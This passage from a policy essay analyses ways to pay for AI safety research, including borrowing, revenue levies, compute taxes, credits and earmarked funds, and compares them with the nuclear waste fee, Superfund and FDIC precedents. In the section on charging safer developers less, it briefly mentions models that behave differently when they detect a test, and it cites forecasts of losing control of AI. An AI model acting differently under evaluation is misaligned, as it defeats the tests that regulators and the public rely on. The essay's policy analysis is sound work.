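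The first row adds little to the case for borrowing. Lenders who feared extinction would charge higher interest, and the living would gain only about $1.50 each a year to spend before extinction. It would also be as good a reason to borrow for any other spending. Safety research differs from most other spending because it may help people survive and repay the loan.

The last row counts against borrowing. An engineered pandemic might kill a tenth of the population but leave the government's debt intact. The survivors would have to repay it from a smaller national income, for a programme that had failed to protect them. Governments could make repayments fall with national income by selling bonds that pay a fixed share of it, as the economist Robert Shiller has proposed, but investors might want a higher return for taking the risk that income falls.

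Humanity's survival would not prove that the safety programme had worked, because the AI systems might have been safe anyway. Later taxpayers would then be paying for something like fire insurance on a house that never burned. Such insurance can still be worth buying, but the owner at the time usually pays the premium.

### Taxpayers without a share or a vote

The argument that later generations should repay the debt because they will be richer depends on who receives the new wealth. If AI doubles national income but a driver still earns $50,000, the repayment takes a smaller share of national income but is no easier for him. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders and the tax system stayed the same, the people who gained least could end up repaying the debt.

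A government could instead promise to repay its borrowing from a future tax on AI profits. That would help a developer that is losing money now but expects to be rich in 2040. The government would still have to define the tax, as it would for a levy today, and trust a later legislature to collect it from companies much more powerful than they are now.

Later taxpayers also have no vote on the loan, a complaint Buchanan made about public debt in general. Rendall replies that every generation leaves burdens and benefits to people it can't consult, and that one should ask instead whether an impartial person could justify the debt to them. Leaving later taxpayers a dangerous technology and no safety research would also be a decision made without their vote.

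Even a loan repaid mostly by people already born raises a problem of consent. If everyone aged 20 to 65 shared the repayments equally, about 40% would come from people who were unborn or under 18 when the borrowing began. For the illustrative programme, each person would pay about $1.35 a year for twenty years, which a parent could reasonably accept on a child's behalf in return for even a tiny improvement in safety. If the government borrowed 1% of GDP a year on the same terms, each person would owe about $840 a year, or nearly $17,000 in all, and a child could fairly object that the owners of the AI companies should have paid first.

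## How each way of paying changes what developers do

Some supporters of a levy want it to pay for evaluators, so they hope developers will carry on much as before, because the income depends on it. Others want it to slow AI down. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* reports that some supporters of compute taxes want to delay job losses by making computing more expensive, while others want a new source of income for governments that now rely on taxing wages. Representative Greg Casar wants an AI tax to both slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme, though a tax that slowed AI a great deal could leave little to tax.

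### Rates that raise money and rates that slow development

A levy of 0.37% on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would pay for the illustrative programme. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that a 1% rise in the price of tokens cuts purchases by slightly more than 1%. If the two companies added the whole levy to their prices, they would therefore sell about 0.4% less. Gan also reports that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that pace, spending on compute grows by about 0.4% a day, the same percentage by which the levy would reduce sales.

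A tax on training compute has more effect because its base is smaller. The rate that would fund the programme, $5 per 10^20 FLOP, adds a little under 4% to the cost of training. If developers cut their training by the same proportion, it would set them back about nine days.

The tax would have to cut training compute by three-quarters to put developers a year behind. On the same assumption about demand, the price would have to quadruple, requiring a tax of $417 on operations that cost $139. The government would still collect about $10 billion a year, 21 times the cost of the programme. Nobody has observed how developers respond to a change that large, and many might leave the country first. A legislature would have to justify such a rate by the harm it prevents, because a $500 million budget for safety research would not be enough to justify it.

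Some members of the next Congress favour rates between these extremes. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) lists Senator Ruben Gallego's proposed 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue and a draft by Senator Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Senate Finance Committee, that leaves the rate open. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that even the "low single-digit rate" Wyden intends could push total taxes above 100% of a data centre's profits in some places. That can happen because the tax falls on revenue. Unless it raised its prices, an operator that keeps $5 of every $100 it receives would lose 60% of its profit to a 3% tax, or 7% to a 0.37% levy.

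Congress could also end a tax break that lets companies write off AI data centres immediately. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports an estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, about six times what the programme would cost.

### The case against taxing compute

Economists who oppose compute taxes usually start from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a government able to tax final goods freely should not also tax the inputs firms use to make them.

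Suppose a company can produce a forecast with $100 of compute or $110 of analysts' time. A 20% tax on compute raises the cost of using compute to $120, so the company hires the analysts. The same forecast now takes $10 more in resources, and the government collects nothing because the company bought no compute. A tax on the forecast would have raised money without giving the company a reason to switch to the more expensive method.

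Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, applies this to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, all of which buy compute as an input. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, adds that the tax builds up at each stage of production, so a product that passes through more companies carries more of it. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that small firms would suffer most because they have the least money to adopt AI.

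Albrecht's other main objection is that data centres are capital, and capital can move. If a tax drives investment away, workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less. Albrecht also doubts that a legislature could define taxable compute. Companies would relabel their computing to escape a narrow definition, and a broad one would cover anything with a processor.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of how taxes should change as AI replaces workers. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, it would tax AI services sold to final consumers and leave business use untaxed. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for monopoly profits. If a chip maker earns far more than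 it needs to keep producing, a government can tax the excess without reducing the supply of chips.

They would tax compute more readily in a later stage, when AI systems own most capital and spend it on their own aims. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on that capital is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4%. Safety research is needed earlier, since much of its purpose is to keep people in control before AI systems become that powerful.

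Korinek held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when the papers came out, and a compute tax would raise Anthropic's costs. Anthropic had no say in the papers, though Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* has since described him as "of Anthropic". However, the Diamond–Mirrlees result is much older than the company, and readers can check the reasoning without trusting him.

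The safety programme would need 0.04% of the $1.4 trillion of AI spending. Critics often object that a compute tax would raise too little to matter, and Michel points out that even a 100% tax on that spending would not cover the federal deficit. That objection has little force against a levy that only has to fund the safety programme.

### When an input can cause harm

The Diamond–Mirrlees result assumes that making and using the input harms nobody outside the transaction. If a factory's coal poisons its neighbours, taxing the coal can leave society better off, because the factory was using too much of it. Korinek and Lockwood list taxing such harms among the standard lessons of public finance, but they state in a footnote that their analysis leaves out existential risk and other harms from AI. The steel comparison therefore applies to a compute tax meant only to raise money, and they take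 no position on a tax meant to reduce risk.

Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate at MIT, is concerned about jobs and has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Michel). Dartmouth's *Study* (2022) reports that economists at Dartmouth and MIT found automation was proceeding about twice as fast as it should, because firms count what they gain from a machine and ignore what the displaced worker loses while retraining. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that a tax on labour-replacing technology can be worthwhile when compensating the people who lose out is costly.

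Even if these economists are right about jobs, their work doesn't give a rate for a levy on catastrophic risk. A model that can design a pathogen may displace no workers yet endanger more lives than a call-centre chatbot that displaces thousands.

Albrecht replies that the reasoning behind the harm argument might justify a subsidy instead of a tax, because computing also has external benefits. Chip makers learn as they produce, which makes chips cheaper for everyone later, and users invent applications that the developers never get paid for. He is wary of both arguments, because anyone can assert an external benefit or harm without measuring it. His examples are mostly about computing in general, though, and a tax limited to the largest training runs would target the activity that safety researchers worry about most. It would still raise the cost of every product built on those models.

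Making compute dearer might not make development safer, either. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers racing to build a dangerous technology. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes everyone safer only if θ × β is greater than α. β is how quickly performance improves with compute, α is how quickly safety improves with compute, and θ is how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

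Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that both kinds of work have square-root returns, and a tax leads each developer to halve its compute without changing the share that goes to each. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19%, because the systems are less capable and easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the lost safety work matters more than the reduction in capability. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. This uncertainty matters little for a levy that sets developers back by a day's growth, but it is a serious problem for one that is supposed to slow them by a year.

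### How developers could avoid a levy

A company can try to avoid a levy by staying just below its threshold. In New York, a developer must pay the assessment once its revenue passes $500 million. If the assessment were $1.73 million, as in the earlier example of six equal shares, and the company kept half of each extra dollar as profit, it would need $3.5 million more in sales to cover it. Only a company that expected revenue between $500 million and $503.5 million would gain by turning customers away. The law's other duties for large developers probably give a company more reason to stay small than the assessment does.

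The compute threshold could matter more if a large tax started there. New York counts later fine-tuning towards its limit of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot stay under it by stopping just short and calling the rest of the training fine-tuning. It can look for ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, as developers already do. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a run of 10^26 operations in two years would produce what takes 8×10^26 today. A tax per operation rewards this efficiency, which saves electricity and money but leaves the public facing an equally capable model.

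Opponents most often mention that developers could move the work abroad. Pascual Restrepo of Yale warned that heavy taxation could push American AI development overseas, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Albrecht names Canada and the Gulf states as possible destinations. A developer that moved a training run of 5×10^26 operations, which costs about $700 million, would save $25 million in tax. That is enough for a developer to consider moving the run if a suitable data centre is available, since the researchers could stay in California and use it remotely.

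Governments can also discourage developers from moving abroad. Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reported that in November President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that do so, though he gave no details and had not yet told his officials. A levy on sales to domestic customers deals with relocation more simply, because developers would still owe it on those sales after moving their servers.

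Companies can also restructure to reduce what they owe. Putting the laboratory in a subsidiary would not help in New York, which counts affiliates' revenue. A technology group might pay less if it bought models from an independent laboratory in which it held a minority stake, provided the department did not treat the two as affiliates. The legal work could cost more than a fee of $1.73 million a year, but a levy of 10% of revenue would make such arrangements worthwhile.

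### Passing the charge to customers

Since April 2020, Britain's digital services tax has taken 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies to groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from these services and more than £25 million from British users, and the first £25 million is exempt. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* (2022) found that the tax raised £358 million in its first year and that five groups paid about 90% of it.

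Amazon raised its fees to British sellers by 2% in September 2020, and Google added a 2% charge for advertisements shown in Britain that November. Amazon's increase added 30 pence to a £15 fee, almost exactly the tax due on the new fee. Deloitte's French law firm, Taj, forecast that the large digital companies would bear only about 5% of the cost of a similar French tax, with consumers and the businesses that use the platforms bearing the rest. An industry association that opposed the tax commissioned that forecast, but the companies' price lists support its general direction.

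These prices don't fully show who bore the cost, because sellers may have absorbed some of the fee or Amazon may have held back other increases. Amazon and Google also had customers with few good alternatives. An AI developer whose customers can switch to an open-weight model has less freedom to raise prices, though if every frontier developer pays the same percentage, the charge doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. The amounts would be small. A charge of 0.37% comes to about seven cents on a $20 monthly subscription, which a developer might not bother to pass on, and $3,700 on a business customer's bill of $1 million.

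If New York charges every large developer the same fixed fee, selling more tokens doesn't increase what a developer owes, so the fee gives it no reason to raise its price or sell less. That makes an equal fee one of the least distorting ways to raise money, although it is the heaviest burden for the smallest firm that has to pay.

The digital services tax gave Google no reason to change how its search engine works, because the tax was the same whatever the results contained. A flat levy on AI revenue would likewise pay for oversight without changing how developers design their models.

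### The levy that changed soft drinks

Britain's levy on soft drinks led manufacturers to change their recipes. The government announced the levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018, which gave them two years to prepare. They paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence a litre on drinks with 5 to 8 grams and 24 pence a litre above that. Pure fruit juice, milk drinks and very small producers were exempt.

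*Impact of the Announcement and Implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough et al., 2020) uses more than 200,000 observations of drinks on supermarket websites between 2015 and 2019. The share of eligible drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar fell from 49% to 15%, and manufacturers made much of this change before the levy took effect. Shop prices for branded drinks in the top tier rose by about 7.5 pence a litre, or 31% of the levy.

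So many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks that the UK soft drinks levy raised about £240 million in its first year, less than half of the £520 million forecast in 2016. An AI institute that had hired staff based on that forecast would have faced a severe budget shortfall.

Many manufacturers responded to the UK's soft drinks levy by cutting sugar to just below the threshold of 5 grams per 100 ml, and the government now plans to lower that threshold to 4.5 grams from January 2028. Developers would probably respond to a tiered AI levy in the same way, by staying just below a threshold.

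The levy was also large compared with the price. On a drink selling for £1 a litre, a manufacturer that cut the sugar from 9 grams to 4.9 saved 24% of the retail price, about 65 times the rate of the levy on AI revenue. The manufacturer could use existing sweeteners, and any laboratory could check the result. Most importantly, the change reduced how much sugar the drinker consumed. A developer that responds to a compute tax by training more efficiently uses less compute but does not necessarily reduce the danger. An AI levy modelled on the sugar levy would need tiers based on what a model can do or how well its safeguards work.

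### Credits for safety research

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel propose adapting existing research tax credits to reward safety directly. Developers would get rewards for basic and applied safety research, and customers would get credits for buying safe AI products. Companies that broke the rules would pay penalties that rose over time, and the government would spend that money on public research on AI safety.

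If penalties finance a research fund, the fund receives nothing when the penalties work, because companies comply. A government could add penalty money to a safety budget but could not rely on it to pay salaries.

Credits cost the government money instead of raising it, and much of that money pays for work that would have happened anyway. If a 20% credit persuades a developer to raise its yearly spending on safety research from $100 million to $120 million, the government gives up $24 million to get $20 million of additional research. Paying the credit only on the increase would reduce the government's cost to $4 million, but a developer might then spend less one year to show a bigger increase the next.

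The developer also has a reason to call more of its work safety research. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, both makes it less likely to do something dangerous and makes it easier to sell. Cybersecurity, content filters and testing for errors are other borderline cases. An auditor would have to judge the purpose of each project, but the people who know that purpose best work for the developer.

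Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured this kind of relabelling. China cut the tax rate from 25% to 15% for firms that qualified as high-technology. One condition was spending at least 3%, 4% or 6% of sales on research, depending on the firm's size. Firms clustered just above those thresholds. By comparing their research and administrative costs, Chen and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the reported research was other spending relabelled as research. China's tax authorities had an established definition of research to apply, but tax law has no agreed definition of safety research.

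A government could avoid judging what a developer's work is for by paying for specified outputs, such as access for independent testers or a published method that outsiders can reproduce. But it would not pay for useful work that nobody had thought to specify.

### Charging safer developers less

A levy could instead vary with assessed risk, along the lines of Faivre and Cen's discounts for companies whose models do well on safety tests. Suppose two developers each have revenue of $50 billion and the programme needs $500 million. The government charges the safer one 0.2% and the other 0.8%, so they pay $100 million and $400 million. If the second developer improves and earns the lower rate too, the levy raises only $200 million. To raise $500 million again, the government has to charge both 0.5%, or $250 million each. The second developer saves $150 million by improving, but the first pays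 $150 million more even though its models are as safe as before. The government could avoid that increase for a while by drawing on reserves.

Even the original $300 million gap may be too small to change an important decision. A company with revenue of $50 billion takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If releasing a model a month early added 10% to that month's revenue, the gain would exceed that gap. The developer might also keep customers it would have lost to a rival.

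The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, has charged riskier banks higher premiums since 1993, judging risk by their capital and supervisors' ratings. But from 1996 to 2006, more than 90% of banks were in the best category and paid no premium, so becoming safer would not have saved most of them money. Bank supervisors could also learn what makes a bank risky from decades of failures, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes.

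To set rates this way, a government would need tests that developers cannot see in advance, access to the model that customers will use, and evidence about models that developers keep for internal use. It would also need a rule for models that behave differently when they detect a test. If it based the rate on reported incidents instead, developers would pay less if they reported fewer incidents.

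*AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) proposes tying the tax rate to real wages and employment, which are easier to observe. An independent body would raise a national sales tax on AI when AI reduced either one, and turn it into a subsidy when wages rose. In the paper's model, any fixed rate does badly if policymakers guess wrong about AI's effect on workers, while the adjustable rate works either way. Wages recover after a mistake, so policymakers can learn as they go, but a safety tax that waited for evidence of a catastrophe would rise too late.

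Discounts can also backfire when developers compete. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often reduces safety. It may bring the competitors closer together, and each then cuts back on safety to win.

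### Debt and the cost of creating risk

Public borrowing doesn't change a developer's costs, which is an advantage on the Diamond–Mirrlees test. But if a planned model will cost evaluators an extra $50 million to test and the government borrows the money, the developer can ignore that cost when deciding whether to build the model. Paying from general taxes has the same effect.

A levy may do less than its supporters expect to make each developer pay for the testing its models require. If one developer's model adds $50 million to the evaluator's costs and six developers share those costs equally, that developer pays $8.3 million of the increase and its competitors pay the rest. Under a levy on revenue, its share depends on its sales, whatever its model costs to test. The developer pays the full $50 million only if it is charged for the evaluator's actual hours, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission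 does with the companies it regulates.

Even then, the developer pays for the test and not for the harm a dangerous model might do, which could be thousands of times larger. A fee set to recover costs is therefore a weak corrective tax, and its effect on developers is closer to that of public borrowing than to that of a tax based on expected damage.

Free safety research may also speed up development. If a public laboratory publishes a cheap way to stop a model from helping with weapons, developers can release capable models sooner. The public gains if the method works, but some of the laboratory's funding has in effect subsidised developers' products.

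### Whether public money replaces private safety work

A developer might do less testing for biological dangers if it knows a government institute will test its model for them. If developers cut their own safety spending by 30 cents for each public dollar, $200 million of research grants would add only $140 million of work.

Economists have studied whether public money replaces private spending on research in general. David, Hall and Toole (2000), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed several decades of studies and found that about a third reported such replacement. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used changes in defence budgets to study government-funded research across rich countries. They found that a 10% increase in this funding led firms to spend about 5% more of their own money on research. This result is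 encouraging, but it may not apply to AI safety, because defence firms could hope to sell what they learned, while a safety method that every competitor can copy offers less reward.

Measuring displacement among AI developers requires knowing what they would otherwise have spent, and their past promises are a poor guide. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured, over four years, to a team researching how to control very capable AI. It disbanded the team the following year, and Fortune reported that the team never received close to that share. Gan notes that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. Researchers led by Yoshua Bengio have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

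A levy could also displace private work. Anthropic would owe about $240 million a year at 0.37% of $65 billion, and its managers might take that from the safety department's budget. Letting the company deduct its safety spending from the levy would remove that incentive, but would lead to more relabelling of other spending as safety spending. A government could also make developers report their safety staff and compute each year, and refuse grants to any that had cut them. For public testing, the simplest protection is to require developers to finish their own tests before the institute begins.

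### Taking compute from customers or from research

Extra safety research at a frontier developer has to take computing power from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether that computing power should come from paying customers or from capability research, which makes AI more powerful. Gan's model follows one developer over the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, the developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

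Capability grows with the square root of research compute, and more capable models also do research faster. The danger at each moment is:

danger = (risk from time spent at this level + risk from each step up × pace) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Slower research gives safety knowledge more months to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also lengthens the exposure at each level. Because of the square root and the growth in compute, halving the research share delays the end of the period by only about four months.

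Gan takes the risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if nothing changes. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, that alone can raise safety's share to 14.8% for the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. If the laboratory does more of the safety work early and less later, with the same loss to customers, the chance falls to 51%. If the chance starts at 25% instead, early safety work reduces it to 14%. These results depend on the assumed risks and on safety research being productive, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real danger.

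Each unit of compute moved from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than one moved from customers. But taking compute from research also delays the day when the laboratory finishes that research and can turn the freed compute over to customers. If customers could then use all of it, they would lose so much from the delay that they would do better to give up compute now. If they could use no more than their original 45%, research should contribute too, and the break-even point is 63.5%.

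Where a laboratory should find compute for safety work depends on how it already divides its compute. When capability research takes more than 64%, slowing it slightly causes little delay, and it is the better source regardless of how much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's stock market filing implies that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025 went to something other than paying customers, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Based on the 2026 figure, Gan concludes that the compute should come from capability research.

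For levies, this favours a tax on training compute over a tax on tokens, because a compute tax makes research more expensive while a token tax charges customers. But in the model a regulator reassigns compute directly, and there are no prices or taxes. The model also shifts much more compute than a funding levy would. For a laboratory that spent $30 billion a year on compute, ten percentage points would be worth $3 billion, six times the annual cost of the illustrative programme.

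A regulator enforcing such shares would face the relabelling problem again, because cloud companies can tell training from serving customers more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research. Gan tested 13 assumptions about how safety research works and found that a fixed rule did almost as well as an informed one, except when safety work also advanced capability. In that case, setting the shares without knowing about the overlap could leave the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary.

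The Anthropic figures are uncertain for a similar reason. The filing does not separate research from free users and the company's internal use, so Gan had to count them together. If free users and internal use accounted for more than nine of the 73 percentage points, research alone would be below 64%, and customers could again be the cheaper source.

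## Designing a dedicated fund

A legislature that charges AI developers can pay the money into its general budget or earmark it for safety work in a dedicated fund. The United States has tried dedicated funds for nuclear waste, polluted land and failed banks, with very different results.

### The argument over earmarking

*The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (Buchanan, 1963) makes the best-known economic case for earmarking. It compares a general budget to a shop that sells different goods only as a bundle. A voter who values AI testing but not quantum research must accept or reject a budget that pays for both. Separate taxes would let her judge whether each is worth what it costs her.

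That reasoning assumes that the people who vote for a service also pay for it. With a levy on developers, most voters pay almost nothing, so they have little reason to oppose a budget of any size. Earmarking does more here to win over developers, who may more readily tolerate a charge that must fund testing and research than one that Congress could spend on roads. O’Neil (2025), in *Taxing AI to serve public good*, lists AI safety research among the possible uses of an earmarked AI tax, which he compares to the American petrol tax that pays for highways.

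Earmarking gives the money some protection from annual budget bargaining, because opponents have to change a law rather than just omit the money from the next budget. But legislatures do change such laws. In the 1920s Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, took money that motorists had paid for roads from the Road Fund and used it for general spending.

Finance ministries usually dislike earmarking because the revenue from a tax depends on its base rather than on how much the work needs. AI revenue could double in a year when testing needs only a tenth more money, or collapse just after a serious incident. Earmarked money may also replace other funding. If a $500 million levy leads Congress to drop $100 million it would otherwise have voted for AI testing, developers pay $500 million but testing gains only $400 million. CAISI has little existing funding for a levy to replace,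 but Britain's AISI receives at least £60 million a year.

Politicians may favour earmarking even when it is wasteful. *Earmarked Taxation* (1999) presents a model in which a parliament seeking votes is more inclined to earmark taxes than one seeking to maximise welfare, and the public pays inefficiently high costs as a result.

### $51 billion and no repository

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, American nuclear power companies paid 0.1 cents into the Nuclear Waste Fund for each kilowatt-hour they generated and sold. In return, the Department of Energy had to start taking away their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. The department chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and applied for a licence in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration abandoned the site and closed the office responsible for it, while the fee continued to raise about $750 million a year.

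The Act also obliged the energy secretary to determine each year whether the fee was too high or too low. He said he could not do this without a site. His department estimated that the fund might end with anything from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus. Silberman (2013), in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, wrote for a federal appeals court that this range was "absolutely useless". The court ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero to Congress. Congress had 90 days to act, as Power Magazine reported, and collection stopped on 16 May 2014.

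The government warned that suspending the fee might pass disposal costs on to future electricity customers. Silberman answered that any change to the fee raises that question. He thought it unfair to charge companies for a "hypothetical option" they might already have paid for.

The balance has kept growing, reaching $51.4 billion at the end of September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Commercial generators had paid in $21.8 billion since 1983, and interest and investment gains had added $37.3 billion. The programme had spent $11.5 billion, about two-thirds of it on Yucca Mountain and other work towards a first repository. In fiscal 2025, the fund earned $1.9 billion in interest and gains and spent $22 million.

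Budget rules make the balance hard to use, as Bearden (2015) explained to a House subcommittee in *Nuclear Waste Fund*. The fund lends its money to the Treasury, which credits it with interest. Each fee a company paid reduced that year's deficit. But the Energy Department can spend the money only after Congress appropriates it, and the appropriation counts towards that year's limit on discretionary spending. A dollar collected in 1990 therefore does not offset a dollar spent in 2026, and the repository has to compete with other programmes for funding almost as if the companies had paid nothing.

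Taxpayers have lost money too, because the companies sued over the missed 1998 deadline and the Treasury pays their damages from general revenue. A House committee memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026) reports payments of $12.2 billion so far, with up to $44 billion still to come.

An AI safety fund could run into the same trouble if Congress charged developers for a laboratory and then never agreed to open it. To avoid this, the law could let the fund spend its income, up to a yearly limit, without a new appropriation. It could also put the levy in escrow if the work stopped. Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund* argues that asking for escrow would have been more measured than the nuclear industry's demand to end the fee.

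### How Superfund lost its taxes

Superfund pays to clean up contaminated land when nobody can make the polluter do it. Congress created the programme in 1980 and funded it with taxes on crude oil, imported petroleum products and 42 basic chemicals, later adding a small tax on corporate income. Companies paid these taxes whether or not they had polluted anything, just as developers with perfect safety records would have to pay an AI levy.

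The Superfund taxes expired on 31 December 1995, and Congress did not renew them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still had contaminated sites to clean up, so it kept spending the fund's balance, and general taxpayers made up the difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues* records that the uncommitted balance fell from $3.8 billion in 1996 to zero by the end of fiscal 2003.

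Congress brought back the chemical tax in July 2022, at double the old rates, and the oil tax in January 2023. According to Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025), the oil tax is now permanent but the chemical tax expires again at the end of 2031. EPA may spend each year's receipts in the following year without a further appropriation. This avoids the problem that arose with the nuclear waste fee and lets EPA know how much money it has before committing it.

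The first forecasts of Superfund tax revenue were far too high. *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) reports that officials expected $2.5 billion for fiscal 2024, but EPA had only about $1.2 billion. Most of the shortfall came from the chemical tax, which brought in $473 million instead of almost $1.7 billion. Importers and manufacturers were still struggling with unfinished tax rules, and Congress had already relied on the forecast when it cut EPA's budget.

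Superfund's reinstated taxes also replaced some of its existing funding. EPA (2025) says the taxes were originally meant to add to Superfund's annual appropriation, but Congress cut that appropriation by $744.5 million in 2024. By fiscal 2026 it was down to $282.8 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). EPA had another $1.61 billion in tax receipts for that year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). The total was about $1.9 billion, compared with appropriations of roughly $1.2 billion a year before the taxes returned. On these figures, clean-up gained about $700 million a year, and more than half of the tax money replaced general funding.

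### Deposit insurance and its loans

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges banks premiums in advance, but it began with public money. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve provided $289 million in 1934, and the FDIC had repaid it by 1948, according to *Original funding of deposit insurance* by Utah's Credit Unions.

After a wave of failures, the FDIC's fund for commercial banks was insolvent by $7 billion at the end of 1991. The FDIC's *A Remarkable Turnaround* describes two ways the agency could borrow. When a bank failed, the FDIC had to pay depositors at once but needed time to sell the bank's loans and property. It covered the gap with working capital from the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender, and planned to repay it from the sales. If the sales fell short, the FDIC could borrow from the Treasury and repay the loan from later premiums.

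Congress raised the limit on Treasury loans to the bank deposit insurance fund from $5 billion to $30 billion in December 1991. It also set a minimum premium of 23 cents per $100 of deposits until the fund held $1.25 for every $100 it insured.

| Date | Fund balance | Owed to the Federal Financing Bank |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1991 | −$7 billion | About $10 billion |
| End of 1992 | −$0.1 billion | About $10 billion |
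| End of 1993 | $13.1 billion | Nothing |

The working-capital debt peaked at $15.1 billion in June 1992, and the FDIC repaid the last $2.5 billion in August 1993. GAO's *Deposit Insurance Funds* found that the FDIC had borrowed nothing from the Treasury itself by the end of September 1993. Most of the money for repayment had therefore come from selling failed banks' assets rather than from later premiums. An AI safety fund would have no such assets to sell, so repayment would depend entirely on its levy.

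Higher premiums and luck both helped to rebuild the fund. Between 1992 and 1994, the FDIC released $12.8 billion it had set aside for bank failures that did not happen. The fund reached its target in May 1995, more than a decade ahead of schedule. The FDIC then cut premiums so far that its income from commercial banks fell from $5.6 billion in 1994 to $25 million in 1997.

The separate insurance fund for savings institutions recovered more slowly because of an old debt. Up to $793 million a year, nearly half of its premiums, paid the interest on bonds from an earlier rescue. By mid-1995 savings institutions were paying at least 23 cents per $100 of deposits, while commercial banks paid 4.4 cents on average, and some savings institutions moved deposits into the cheaper fund. Congress responded in 1996 by spreading the interest across all insured institutions. AI developers might similarly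 avoid a jurisdiction that charged them for past borrowing if neighbouring ones did not.

The FDIC may now borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury. Under the U.S. Code's *Borrowing authority*, it must first agree on a repayment schedule and show that its premiums will cover the loan and interest.

The euro area's Single Resolution Fund pays for winding up failing banks. Banks began contributing in 2016, and by the end of 2023 the fund had reached its target of 1% of insured deposits, or about €78 billion. Regular contributions then stopped. A crisis could use up that sum, so governments agreed that their joint rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, would lend up to €68 billion more, which banks would repay over the next few years. Every euro country had to ratify the agreement, but Italy's parliament rejected it in December 2023, so the extra credit was not available.

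A target like the European one suits a fund for rare emergencies, which can stop collecting once it has saved enough. AI evaluation costs money every year, so a target makes sense for an AI safety fund's reserve but not for the whole levy. The Italian vote is also a reason to agree on any credit line before the levy begins.

### Rules for a combined fund

The illustrative programme, at $500 million a year, could borrow for its first two years and charge developers from the third. The delay would let the tax office define AI revenue and check actual tax returns before the programme relied on the levy to pay salaries. With 4.5% interest and payments at the end of each year, the fund would owe $1.02 billion after two years. Eight equal annual payments of $155 million would clear the debt by the end of year ten.

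Congress should pass the levy in the same law as the loan, because it might never agree on one afterwards. Even then, a later Congress could repeal the levy. If that happened at the end of year four, taxpayers would have to take over a debt of about $800 million.

From year three, the fund would set its rate as follows:

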